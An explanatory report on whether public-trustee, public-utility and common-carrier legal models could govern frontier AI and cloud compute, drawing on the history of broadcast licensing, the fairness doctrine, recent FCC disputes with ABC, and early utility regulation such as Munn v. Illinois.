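# Public-trustee, public-utility and common-carrier models for governing frontier AI

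## What are public trustees, public utilities and common carriers, and what in AI could become one?

Public trustees, public utilities and common carriers are private businesses that have special duties under American law because the public depends on what they supply. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, Congress, the states and the courts used these models to govern railways, telegraphs, telephones, gas, electricity and broadcasting. Some lawyers, economists and politicians now propose applying them to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and to the computing power, or compute, used to build and run it.

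A public trustee holds a licence and must use its own judgement in the public's interest. A common carrier must carry for anyone who pays, on equal terms, without applying its own judgement. A public utility must serve everyone in its territory at prices that a regulator approves. People often use these terms loosely, which does some harm because a trustee's duty to use its judgement well is nearly the opposite of a carrier's duty not to use it.

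### Three sets of duties

The carrier's duty began in English common law, with businesses such as inns, ferries and mills. Jermyn and Zimmerman (2025) explain in *Utilities' Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification* that a ferry or mill took so much capital that competition was impractical, or might even leave a community with no service. But a lone operator could overcharge people or turn them away, so judges required him to serve anyone who came. In 1860 Congress extended the idea to the telegraph by requiring the transcontinental line to transmit messages impartially, in the order they arrived, according to the think tank Brookings in *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important*.

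Telephone companies' duties are now set out in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code. A carrier must furnish service "upon reasonable request", keep its charges just and reasonable, publish them, and refrain from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination". Because the law bars only discrimination that is unjust or unreasonable, a carrier may sort its traffic into classes, such as day and night or press and government, and charge each class differently, so long as it treats similar customers the same. People disagree about what makes a business a common carrier. Yoo (2023), in *What's in a Name?*, finds no support in the statutes for putting social media companies in the category. He examines proposed tests such as whether the industry affects the public interest, whether the firm has monopoly power, and whether it is in transport or communication.

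A public utility has much the same duties to its customers, and others besides. NARUC, the state regulators' association, says in its *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies* that a utility must serve all who apply, provide safe and adequate service, treat customers on equal terms, and charge only a just and reasonable price. In return, the utility is protected from competition and may take land for its lines if it compensates the owner. The Minnesota PUC, that state's utility regulator, calls this bargain a "Regulatory Compact", under which the company may recover its reasonable costs and earn a fair return on its investments. The bargain also covers territory in South Dakota, where, according to the South Dakota PUC, the legislature drew the boundaries in 1975 and each electric company has both the exclusive right to sell power within its territory and the obligation to supply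 it on request. Jermyn and Zimmerman add that a utility must generally make all reasonable extensions of its lines, including some that lose money.

Common carriers and public utilities overlap, and a telephone company has often been both. But a common carrier can have competitors. A bus line can face rivals on every route, and all it has to do is take the passengers who turn up. A utility has no rivals, so a regulator reviews its prices, spending and plans for new facilities.

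Public trusteeship developed in radio regulation. When Congress wrote the first lasting broadcasting law in 1927, some members wanted to treat stations as utilities or common carriers, open to all who wished to speak. The majority refused, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), and the Communications Act of 1934 states that a broadcaster is not a common carrier. Instead, a station received a renewable three-year licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), on condition that it served the public interest. By 1973 this meant covering important public issues adequately and reflecting differing views on them fairly. Each station decided how to do that, but it could lose its licence if it failed.

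### One unwelcome customer

The contrast is clearest when somebody the company dislikes asks for service. In January 1970 an organisation of businessmen opposed to the Vietnam war complained to the FCC that WTOP, a Washington radio station, had refused to sell them time for a series of one-minute announcements. WTOP's policy was not to sell such time for views on controversial issues. It replied that it covered the war fully and fairly, and had put critics of the war on the air many times. The FCC sided with WTOP, an appeals court sided with the businessmen, and in 1973 the Supreme Court sided with WTOP. The station had to cover the war fairly for its listeners, but it did not have to sell the businessmen airtime.

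A telephone company in the same position had much less freedom. In Bridgeport, Connecticut, a Nazi group ran a telephone line that played recorded antisemitic and anti-Black messages. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Phone Co. Disconnects Nazis* that the company at first maintained that it could not end the service without an order from the state utilities commission. The commission had received many complaints but said it could not give the order without a proper report that the use was unlawful. The company disconnected the line only after the city's police told it that the group was breaking the law. The principle was already old. In *Danaher v. Southwestern Telegraph & Telephone Company* (1910), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a telephone company could not refuse anyone who offered to pay its rates and follow its reasonable rules.

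Even so, a telephone company is not a carrier in everything it does. In 1987 a court allowed Mountain Bell to ban recorded pornography from its lines. The judges thought the company resembled "a small radio station" because many callers could hear one recording at once, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phone Firms Can Ban 'Dial-a-Porn' Lines, Court Says*. The Bridgeport company might have been free to act sooner under that reasoning.

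Now suppose the same group rents an office and asks for electricity. The power company must connect it, charge it the approved rate for customers of its class, and keep supplying it. Even if the office is at the unprofitable edge of its territory, the company must run a line there as long as the extension is reasonable. In a 1917 case about a New York gas company, the Supreme Court said such firms "may not pick and choose". The company could refuse power for an illegal use, but not because of its opinion of the customer.

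Three other kinds of public control are easy to confuse with these models. Antitrust law acts after the fact and case by case (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*), whereas the three models set a firm's duties in advance. Product-safety regulation, such as crash tests for cars, governs how a product must perform but lets the seller choose its customers and price. Public ownership removes the private owner. The federal government used the Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, to bring power to communities that private companies had considered unprofitable and refused to serve (Fortune, 2026).

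### The AI stack

"AI" is too broad to regulate as a carrier or a utility. Lawyers and engineers usually divide the industry into four layers, together called the AI stack, in which each layer depends on the one below.

The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI (80 to 95 per cent, by 2023 estimates), the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest ones. The next layer is cloud computing, the renting out of time on large banks of computers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud hold nearly two-thirds of that market worldwide, according to *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025).

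The next layer is foundation models, which are broadly trained models that others can build on. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to such models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. OpenAI had held half the market at the end of 2023. The top layer is the applications that people use, such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Cursor and the legal assistant Harvey.

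The same firms operate at several layers of the AI industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing, offer models and own major applications. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these larger companies for computing and have received billions of dollars in investment from them. A start-up's supplier may therefore also be its competitor, or own a share of its competitor.

AI companies use compute for training and inference. In training, an algorithm works through a very large body of data and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, until they capture the patterns in the data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or do a task. Training is a large expense that comes before the first sale. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Meta used $25 million worth of chips to train one of its early 2023 models, a small amount by present standards.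 Each use of the model adds an inference cost, and the total can exceed the cost of training. By one estimate from the same period, Microsoft would need more than 20,000 servers, with eight chips each, to offer ChatGPT to all users of its search engine.

A developer that is training a model is not yet serving anybody, so a legal duty to serve would not apply to it. The duty could apply to a cloud company that sells the developer computing power, or to the developer once it begins to sell access to the model.

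That access usually runs through an application programming interface (API). Another firm's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the answer comes back. The weights never leave the developer's control, so it can meter, charge, slow down or cut off each customer. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can download, change and run them elsewhere. The developer may still impose licence terms, but it can't cut off access to copies that others run themselves.

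Cloud computing looks most like a utility. Nie and colleagues point out that it is easy to meter and that one customer's computing is much like another's. The API looks more like common carriage, and Ramzanali and Rajan propose a nondiscrimination rule for it. The fit is looser, though, because a model composes its own words, while a telephone company carries its customers' words. A developer decides what its model will discuss and what it will refuse, which makes the developer somewhat like a radio station and the public-trustee model relevant. Chips are the least promising candidate, since Nvidia sells goods rather than a continuing service, and governments have mostly approached that layer with subsidies.

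None of these matches is exact. NARUC quotes a textbook definition in which a utility supplies customers through "permanent physical connections" to their premises. An AI developer has no such connections, since its customers reach it over networks that others own.

### Four aims

Proposals to put AI under one of these models tend to have several aims at once. In June 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, then running in Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate, called for public ownership of AI and for regulating AI firms as utilities. He cited a changed social contract and the danger of "human demise", according to Bridge Michigan's *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*. Senator Mark Warner presented a package the following month that covers infrastructure, competition and safety, the workforce and national security, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026),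 by the law firm King & Spalding. The four aims to distinguish here are fair access, fair prices, limits on private power, and safety.

Nondiscrimination rules are designed to secure fair access in cases like that of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on a version of Claude. In the spring of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic then gave the company five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan note that Anthropic also had its own coding tool to sell.

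A rule against discrimination would do little to keep prices fair, because a dominant firm can charge all its customers the same inflated price without discriminating against any of them. Lowering that price requires either competition or a regulator with power over rates. But a spokesperson for Mallory McMorrow, one of El-Sayed's opponents, called utility regulation in Michigan "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive".

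Limits on private power concern who gets to decide. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that Parler could not effectively remove posts that incited violence. Nie and colleagues give this as an example of a decision that no private company should be able to make alone. Price regulation would not have affected the decision. A common carrier's duty would have required Amazon to keep hosting Parler unless Parler's use was unlawful. Under a trustee's duty, Amazon could still have made the decision but would have had to answer for it afterwards.

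Amazon's stated reason for refusing to serve Parler was the risk of violence, so the case looks different from a safety perspective. Refusing service is one of the main ways an AI developer can stop a customer from using its model for fraud or an attack, and a carrier's duty to serve restricts refusals. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore make exceptions for unlawful activity, for the AI efforts of hostile nations and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Narrow exceptions would force developers to serve some dangerous customers, while broad ones would let a developer drop a rival by calling it a security risk.

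Lowering prices or changing shareholders does not make a dangerous model safer. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to the public. El-Sayed supports the idea, but he said that owning the stock "doesn't help you" if nobody enforces the safety requirements and a catastrophe follows.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), by a former chair of the FCC, links the aims more closely. It recommends rules on fair access first and oversight second, including safety evaluation and audits, arguing that nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. That is true, but it does not show that fair-access rules should come first, because an audit requires access only for the auditor. A government could inspect a company that sells to nobody, or require a company to sell to everybody without ever inspecting it.

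Whether the old models suit AI therefore depends on whether the conditions that justified them hold for AI, and whether the regimes would give the public real oversight, including over dangerous systems. On the first question, judges imposed duties on ferries because a second ferry was impractical, and Congress licensed radio stations because there were too few frequencies to go round. The law does not confine such duties to a fixed list of industries. The Supreme Court held in 1934 that any industry may come under public control "for adequate reason", which leaves open what an adequate reason would be for a cloud company or a model developer. On the second, Wisconsin's utility law of 1907 required the state's commission to value each company's property, track its construction, prescribe its accounts, audit them and stay informed about its management. A regulator with those powers over an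 AI developer would know a great deal about its business but might still not know what its newest model could do.

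## How did the public-trustee model work for broadcasting?

Broadcasting is the main American example of the public-trustee model. The federal government has used the model for about a century, and for most of that time it issued broadcast licences for free. In 2026, FCC staff still described broadcasters as trustees who voluntarily accept duties in exchange for a licence.

### Interference and the Radio Act

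Congress passed its first general radio law in 1912, when radio was mainly for ships. Operators needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but the law set aside no frequencies for broadcasting, which did not yet exist as a business. The first broadcast stations appeared in 1921, and the secretary, Herbert Hoover, put them all on two frequencies. When those filled up, he opened 96 channels. Those filled up too, so he made stations share channels by limiting their power and hours. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943) that by November 1925 there were almost 600 stations and 175 applications for more, and no channel was free.

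Hoover then lost what power he had. One court had already held that he could not refuse a qualified applicant on the grounds that a new station would cause interference. In April 1926 another ruled that Zenith, a radio manufacturer, had broken no law by using a frequency he had not assigned to it. The acting Attorney General agreed in July, and the next day Hoover stopped regulating and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, on any frequency they liked, while existing stations switched channels and raised their power. The stations interfered with each other so much that, as Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court, "nobody could be heard."

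The economist Thomas Hazlett argues instead that judges were starting to solve interference between stations with ordinary property law, and that Congress stepped in partly to stop them. In November 1926 an Illinois state judge ordered a newcomer to stop interfering with the Chicago station WGN, ruling that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it. In December Congress required licensees to sign away any claim to own a frequency, and in February 1927 it passed the Radio Act, which created a five-member Federal Radio Commission to issue licences. The Communications Act of 1934 kept the scheme almost unchanged and transferred it to the FCC.

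### How a licence worked

Under the 1934 Act a company could use a channel but not own it, and it paid nothing for its three-year licence. To get a licence, an applicant had to persuade the commission that its station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress borrowed that phrase from utility law and never defined it.

The radio networks argued in the 1943 case that the law only let the commission keep signals apart, like a traffic officer. Frankfurter replied that this would leave it unable to do its job. If two applicants both had the money and engineers to run a station but only one channel was free, the commission could not use technical standards to choose between them and had to compare the service each would give the public.

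The FCC chose between competing applicants in comparative hearings, which the Supreme Court made compulsory in 1945 whenever granting one application would rule out another. In a 1965 policy statement the FCC listed what it weighed: whether the applicant owned other media, whether the owners would work at the station themselves, their programme plans, their past record and character, and how efficiently they would use the frequency. The FCC was mostly judging promises, and applicants learned to make them. Some recruited local partners who promised to move to town and run the station. In 1993 a federal appeals court threw out the preference for owner-managers because the FCC, after 28 years, could produce no evidence that their stations served the public better.

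A station had to apply to renew its licence when the term ended. Members of the public could petition the FCC to deny the renewal, and a rival could apply for the same channel and demand a comparative hearing against the incumbent. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 abolished those hearings, and the FCC now considers rivals only after it has turned the incumbent down. Licences now last eight years. The FCC can also revoke a licence mid-term, but it then bears the burden of proof, which normally falls on the station at renewal.

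Owners could sell their stations if the FCC approved the buyer. Since 1952 the law has barred the FCC from considering whether someone else would serve the public better than the proposed buyer. The FCC therefore compared applicants when it first awarded a channel, but not when the channel was sold. Much of the price of a profitable station was for the licence, which the FCC had issued for free.

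The licence also gave the FCC power over the national networks, which it did not license as networks. By the end of 1938 stations affiliated with them used more than 97 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power. Affiliates of NBC and CBS usually had to promise not to carry any other network's programmes. When a smaller network, Mutual, won the exclusive rights to baseball's World Series in 1939, NBC and CBS held their affiliates to that promise, and thousands of people in towns with no other station could not hear the games. The FCC had no direct authority over such contracts, so in 1941 it announced rules under which it would refuse a licence to any station that signed one. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943. NBC, which had two networks, sold one that year, and the buyer renamed it ABC.

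### The scarcity argument

The networks had also objected that the rules violated their freedom of speech. Frankfurter answered that radio differs from other ways of speaking because there is not enough spectrum for everyone who wants to use it. If refusing a licence denied free speech, every disappointed applicant would have a constitutional claim, and licensing would be impossible.

The Supreme Court made the argument more fully 26 years later in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), a case that began with a 15-minute programme on a small Pennsylvania station. In November 1964 the evangelist Billy James Hargis told listeners that the journalist Fred Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges, had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication, and had written a book to smear Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. Cook asked for free airtime to reply. The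 station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent. It reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, all 100 have the same right to speak, but the government has to turn 90 away or nobody will be heard. The ten who get a licence therefore have no better constitutional claim than those denied one. The government could have made all 100 take turns on the air, so it may take the milder step of requiring each licensee to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the other 90. In the Court's view, the free-speech rights of listeners and viewers matter most.

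The station's lawyers said that new technology had ended the shortage. The Court doubted this because new uses for the spectrum were growing as quickly as its capacity. It added that even if new channels opened, existing broadcasters would keep the loyal audiences, network contracts and long experience they had gained because the government chose them early. This second argument might apply to AI better than the first, though someone would have to show that the government gave today's AI developers their position.

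The justices also said that the case did not involve an order forbidding a station to carry a programme, government censorship of a programme, or an "official government view dominating public broadcasting", any of which would raise more serious questions.

### The fairness doctrine

Cook won under the fairness doctrine, the most specific duty American regulators ever derived from the words "public interest". The Federal Radio Commission stated the idea in 1929, and the FCC gave it lasting form in a 1949 report. The doctrine required full and fair coverage, which WTOP said it had provided in the dispute over the Vietnam war. If no sponsor would pay for an opposing view, a station had to carry it at its own expense, and if nobody offered a suitable programme, the station had to find or make one.

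The general duty let the station choose who spoke for each side, but two narrower rules, which the FCC codified in 1967, specified who had to be offered time. A station that broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a public issue had one week to notify the person, send them a tape, script or summary of the attack, and offer them a chance to respond on air. A station that endorsed a political candidate had 24 hours to offer the other candidates airtime.

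The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring broadcasts itself. A complainant had to show that the station's programmes as a whole had neglected one side, which generally required many hours of listening. In fiscal years 1973 and 1974, the FCC received 4,280 formal complaints and ruled against the station in 19. Some rulings still had large effects. In 1967 the FCC decided that cigarette advertisements raised a controversial issue of public importance, and stations had to run a substantial number of anti-smoking messages for free until Congress took cigarette advertising off the air in 1971.

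People could also use the doctrine for political ends. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976) that the Democratic Party had helped pay for Cook's book, and that Cook's complaint was part of a campaign Democrats had organised against right-wing radio. A participant told Friendly that the plan was to demand so much free reply time that stations would find such broadcasts too expensive and drop them. In *Red Lion*, the Court had called the danger of self-censorship speculative, but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage of public issues.

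By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. Stations that covered them heavily ran up legal bills, and could make complaints unlikely by avoiding controversy altogether. The test case involved a television station in Syracuse, New York, that had carried advertisements for a nuclear power plant. In 1987 Congress voted to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August. The rules on personal attacks and political endorsements lasted until 2000.

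The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), by Hazlett and David Sosa. They reasoned that if the doctrine had suppressed discussion, discussion should have increased once it ended. They used yearly listings of radio stations' formats from 1975 to 1995 and grouped news, talk and public affairs as informational programming. The share of AM stations with an informational format rose from about 7 per cent in 1987 to about 28 per cent in 1995.

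That is a big change, and its timing fits their theory, but AM radio was also changing in other ways in those years. Music listeners were leaving for FM, which sounded better, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. Satellites made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's programme went national in August 1988. The AM decline had begun in the 1970s, when informational formats were growing only slowly, which supports Hazlett and Sosa's theory. The effect of national talk shows is harder to separate from the end of the doctrine, which may itself have made them possible. Under the doctrine, every station that carried a show with one strong point of view would have faced demands for reply time.

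The study also measures only one of the doctrine's two aims, because a station's format shows how much talk it broadcasts but not whether it airs opposing views. In 2007 the Center for American Progress and Free Press, two organisations on the left, examined the 257 news and talk stations of the five largest commercial owners and classed 91 per cent of their weekday talk programming as conservative. They blamed concentrated ownership more than the end of the doctrine. Overall, the evidence suggests that the doctrine reduced stations' coverage of public affairs, but the evidence on whether listeners heard more sides is much weaker.

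### How often stations lost their licences

The early commission was willing to refuse renewals because of what a station broadcast. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of KFKB, a station run by a Kansas doctor named John Brinkley. On air he read letters from listeners he had never met and prescribed medicines by number, and the druggists who sold them paid him a share. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1931, holding that judging a station by its past conduct was not censorship. Brinkley moved to a more powerful transmitter just across the Mexican border.

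Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher, lost Trinity Methodist Church's radio station in 1931 after attacking Catholics, Jews, judges and city officials on the air. Some of the officials were corrupt. The same appeals court ruled that he could still say what he liked, but not over a licensed frequency. The commission could use the same power against Brinkley, whose patients could have been physically harmed, and against Shuler, whose offence was mainly his opinions.

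After that, refusals were rare. According to counts published in the *Journal of Broadcasting*, fewer than 150 stations lost their licences between 1934 and 1978. By 1978 more than 9,000 stations were on the air, each applying for renewal every three years. Stations typically lost their licences for lying to the FCC, changing hands without permission or breaking technical rules, and seldom mainly for their programming. Only WXUR, in Media, Pennsylvania, lost its licence largely over the fairness doctrine, in the early 1970s, and the appeals judges who upheld that decision agreed with one another only that the station had misled the FCC about its programme plans.

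The strongest argument that the system could work is the case of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, although the FCC handled the case badly. About 45 per cent of the people in WLBT's area were Black. The station promoted segregation, and in 1955 it put up a sign blaming cable trouble when NBC interviewed Thurgood Marshall, who was then leading the legal fight against segregated schools. In 1964 the United Church of Christ and local Black residents asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence, using volunteers' records of a week of its broadcasts. The FCC held that members of the public had no legal standing to object, and renewed the licence for one year.

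An appeals court reversed the renewal in 1966, in an opinion by the future chief justice Warren Burger, and ordered a hearing. The FCC held one and renewed the licence again, for three years. In 1969 the court took the licence away itself and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A nonprofit group ran the station from 1971, and the FCC did not settle on a permanent, majority-Black ownership group until the end of that decade. The public did get a racist trustee removed, but it took about seven years, a church with money for lawyers, and a court willing to overrule the regulator twice.

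In the 1970s, FCC staff could renew an AM station's licence without referring it to the commissioners if at least 8 per cent of its programming was non-entertainment. A station that met this quota had little reason to fear losing its licence. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of the system, that such fear made stations behave well, although the number of renewals the FCC refused cannot disprove it.

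### Coase and the auctions

In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), the economist Ronald Coase attacked the system's premise that the government must choose who gets each frequency because frequencies are scarce. Nearly all resources are scarce, he wrote, including land, labour and capital, and price ordinarily determines who gets them. Nobody concludes that the government must give each plot of land to the applicant who would use it best.

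In Coase's account, the chaos of 1926 came from the lack of property rights. The same would happen with land that anyone could use, where one person would plant a crop and another would build a house on it. His remedy was to define who has the right to do what and then let people trade. Once rights are clear, whoever can make the most valuable use of a frequency can buy it, regardless of who held it first. When he proposed this to the FCC in 1959, a commissioner asked him whether it was a big joke. Coase also thought the "public interest" test had no definite meaning and led the commission to judge speech in a way nobody would accept for newspapers.

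Coase argued that an auction can choose between two qualified applicants for the same channel without anyone judging their programmes. This undermines Frankfurter's argument in the 1943 opinion, which assumed that somebody must judge which applicant would serve the public better.

One reply is that willingness to pay is a poor guide to what the public needs from broadcasting. A commercial station earns its money from advertisers, so its bid reflects what its audience is worth to them. Coase accepted that this was a defect and thought the cure was to let viewers pay for programmes. The economist Dallas Smythe had also objected to an earlier auction proposal in 1952, on the grounds that police forces, the armed services and other public users should not have to outbid businesses. But they already compete with businesses to buy land and vehicles. *Red Lion* offers a better defence, arguing that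 the government has forbidden most people to speak on a frequency so that one company can, and that the company owes something in return. Selling the licence does not remove the prohibition, but a company that has paid full price can say that it has already given the public its due.

Policy slowly moved towards what Coase had proposed. In the 1980s the FCC awarded many mobile-telephone licences by lottery, and thousands of speculators entered. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million, and spectrum auctions have since raised more than $200 billion. Since 1997 the FCC has also had to auction most new commercial broadcast licences.

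Existing broadcasters, however, kept their licenses and went on renewing them for free. In an auction that ended in 2017, the FCC paid television stations about $10 billion to give up frequencies they had never legally owned. Mobile companies and other bidders bought those frequencies for nearly $20 billion.

### Pressure on broadcasters in 2025 and 2026

The fairness doctrine is gone, but the statute still contains the public-interest standard and the FCC's power over licence renewals. Since 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has used both against broadcasters that President Trump dislikes. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) reports that the agency opened investigations into allegedly biased coverage of Trump by ABC, CBS and NBC stations. It also reports that Paramount, Nexstar, Verizon and other companies that needed FCC approval for mergers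 agreed to give up their diversity programmes. ABC temporarily suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel in September 2025 after Carr criticised one of his monologues. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said of the network, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*.

On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC to apply within a month to renew the licences of all eight of its television stations. The licences had between two and a half and just over five years left, according to the dates in ABC's lawsuit (ABC 2026). The FCC said it was investigating whether ABC had discriminated in employment by race or sex, that ABC's answers had been inadequate, and that early renewal would also let it check whether the stations had served the public interest. ABC replied, in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026),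 that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years until 27 April, the day before the order. That same day, Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about the First Lady.

Commissioner Anna Gomez (2026), the FCC's only Democrat, pointed out that taking a licence away could require years of hearings and appeals. The threat of losing a licence can influence a broadcaster much sooner. In July, ABC and NBC chose not to broadcast a prime-time address by President Trump. He said they should lose their licences, and Carr said the FCC would consider ABC's decision when it reviewed the renewals.

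ABC sued in August. The FCC argued that a district court could not hear the case because Congress had sent such challenges to the appeals courts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan rejected that argument and ordered the FCC to halt the early renewals while the lawsuit continues. She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing retaliation for protected speech. She wrote that Carr "has taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders" and cited at least 11 occasions on which Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take ABC's licences.

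She also found that ABC had already changed what it broadcast. It had put an interview with the politician James Talarico on YouTube instead of television, according to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*. The Supreme Court considered this kind of self-censorship speculative in *Red Lion*, but it happened here without the FCC refusing any licences.

The ruling is limited. AliKhan declined to forbid the FCC from threatening ABC in other ways, and the FCC's other investigations can continue. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that Carr says the FCC will appeal.

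Other critics have struggled to get a court to rule. In November 2025 a group of former FCC officials from both parties asked the agency to repeal its policy against "news distortion", which Carr has cited as a ground for punishing stations. He answered online, "How about no," according to TV Tech's *Critics Sue to Force an FCC Ruling on 'News Distortion' Policy*. FCC staff dismissed the petition on procedural grounds in a two-page letter in June 2026. Gomez objected that only a decision by the full commission can go to court, so action by staff prevents judges from reviewing the policy. In September an appeals court declined to order the FCC to respond, reports Clough (2026), in *DC Circ. Denies Bid To Force FCC Action On News Policy*. A group challenging the renewal of a Fox station's licence has the same complaint from the other side of politics. By July its appeal to the full commission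 had gone unanswered for 17 months (GlobeNewswire's *FCC Veterans File Amicus Supporting Media and Democracy Project* (2026)).

Carr's defenders say he is enforcing old law. Suhr notes in *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check* that the owner of Star Stations lost his licences in the 1970s after slanting the news towards candidates he favoured, although nothing his stations reported was false. The FCC also reviewed the licence of KMPC in Los Angeles, whose owner had told his staff to slant the news against people he disliked, including prominent Democrats, but the case ended when he died in 1951. Suhr represents a group that filed a brief in the ABC case. These precedents show that the FCC has long treated deliberate slanting as a breach of trust. They give less support to the order against ABC, which the FCC justified on grounds of employment discrimination, an explanation that AliKhan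 did not find credible.

Carr is not the first official to see that a licence can be used to put pressure on a broadcaster. In September 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Challengers, some of them with ties to Nixon, then opposed the renewal of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, after heavy legal costs. A standard as loose as "the public interest" lets a regulator start a proceeding over almost anything, and the proceeding is costly for the station even if its licence is renewed.

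### The public trust doctrine

The public trust doctrine, an older body of law with a confusingly similar name, makes the state the trustee rather than the broadcaster. The state holds certain natural resources, traditionally navigable waters and the land beneath them, for the benefit of the public, and courts can stop it from giving them away.

The leading case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the railroad more than 1,000 acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, including most of Chicago's harbour. It repealed the grant four years later, but the railroad went on claiming the land, and in 1883 the state sued. The Supreme Court sided with the state. It ruled that Illinois could grant private owners small parcels for wharves and docks, which help the public use the water, but could not give up control of a whole harbour, just as it could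 not give up its police powers.

California's Supreme Court extended the idea in 1983, in a case about Mono Lake. Los Angeles had held permits since 1940 to divert water from four of the five streams that feed the lake, and by the time of the lawsuit the lake's surface had shrunk by about a third. The officials who granted the permits had believed they had no power to refuse, whatever the damage. The court held that the state must take the trust into account when it allocates water, protect the lake where feasible, and keep supervising the diversions after it approves them. No permit holder could acquire a permanent right to harm what the trust protects. The state could still allow some diversions, because the city needed water. In 1994 California's water board cut them back so that the lake could rise.

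Treating a broadcaster as a trustee gives the government power over a private company, whereas the public trust doctrine lets citizens challenge the government when officials have been too generous to a private company, as the environmental groups did at Mono Lake. In broadcasting, the residents of Jackson got a hearing only after a court created a similar right. The older public trust doctrine is narrower, however. It protects resources that the state already holds for everyone, such as a lake, and courts have been slow to apply it to things that private companies build.

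## How did utility and common-carrier rules work for railways, telephones and electricity?

Railways, telephone companies and electric utilities came under regulation differently from broadcasters. A broadcaster's duties came with its licence to use frequencies that the government controlled. Railways and warehouse operators owned their tracks and buildings, so legislators first had to establish that they could set the prices private owners charged for the use of their property.

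### From inns to grain elevators

The common-law duty of inns and ferries to serve all comers offered a precedent, and it had always had exceptions. As Sitaraman (2023) recounts in *Deplatforming*, an innkeeper could turn a traveller away if the house was full or the traveller would not pay or was a danger to other guests. In an 1835 case about a steamboat, the American judge Joseph Story said the owners could refuse a suspected thief before he had stolen anything. By 1911 a legal treatise also listed reasons that did not justify refusal, such as the customer being "disagreeable" or "immoral".

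Illinois applied the old idea to Chicago's grain elevators, the huge warehouses that moved grain between railway cars and ships. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through them on its way east. In 1874 nine firms controlled all 14 elevators, and each January they agreed on the year's prices and published them in the newspapers. An 1871 state law required operators to have a licence and capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first 30 days of storage. Munn & Scott charged more and had no licence, so a court fined the firm $100.

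The firm argued that the law took its property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on a seventeenth-century treatise on ports by the English judge Matthew Hale. Hale had written that a man may charge what he likes for the use of his own wharf, but only a reasonable price if it is the only wharf in the port, because the wharf is then "affected with a public interest". Waite thought the same was true of grain elevators that stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed.

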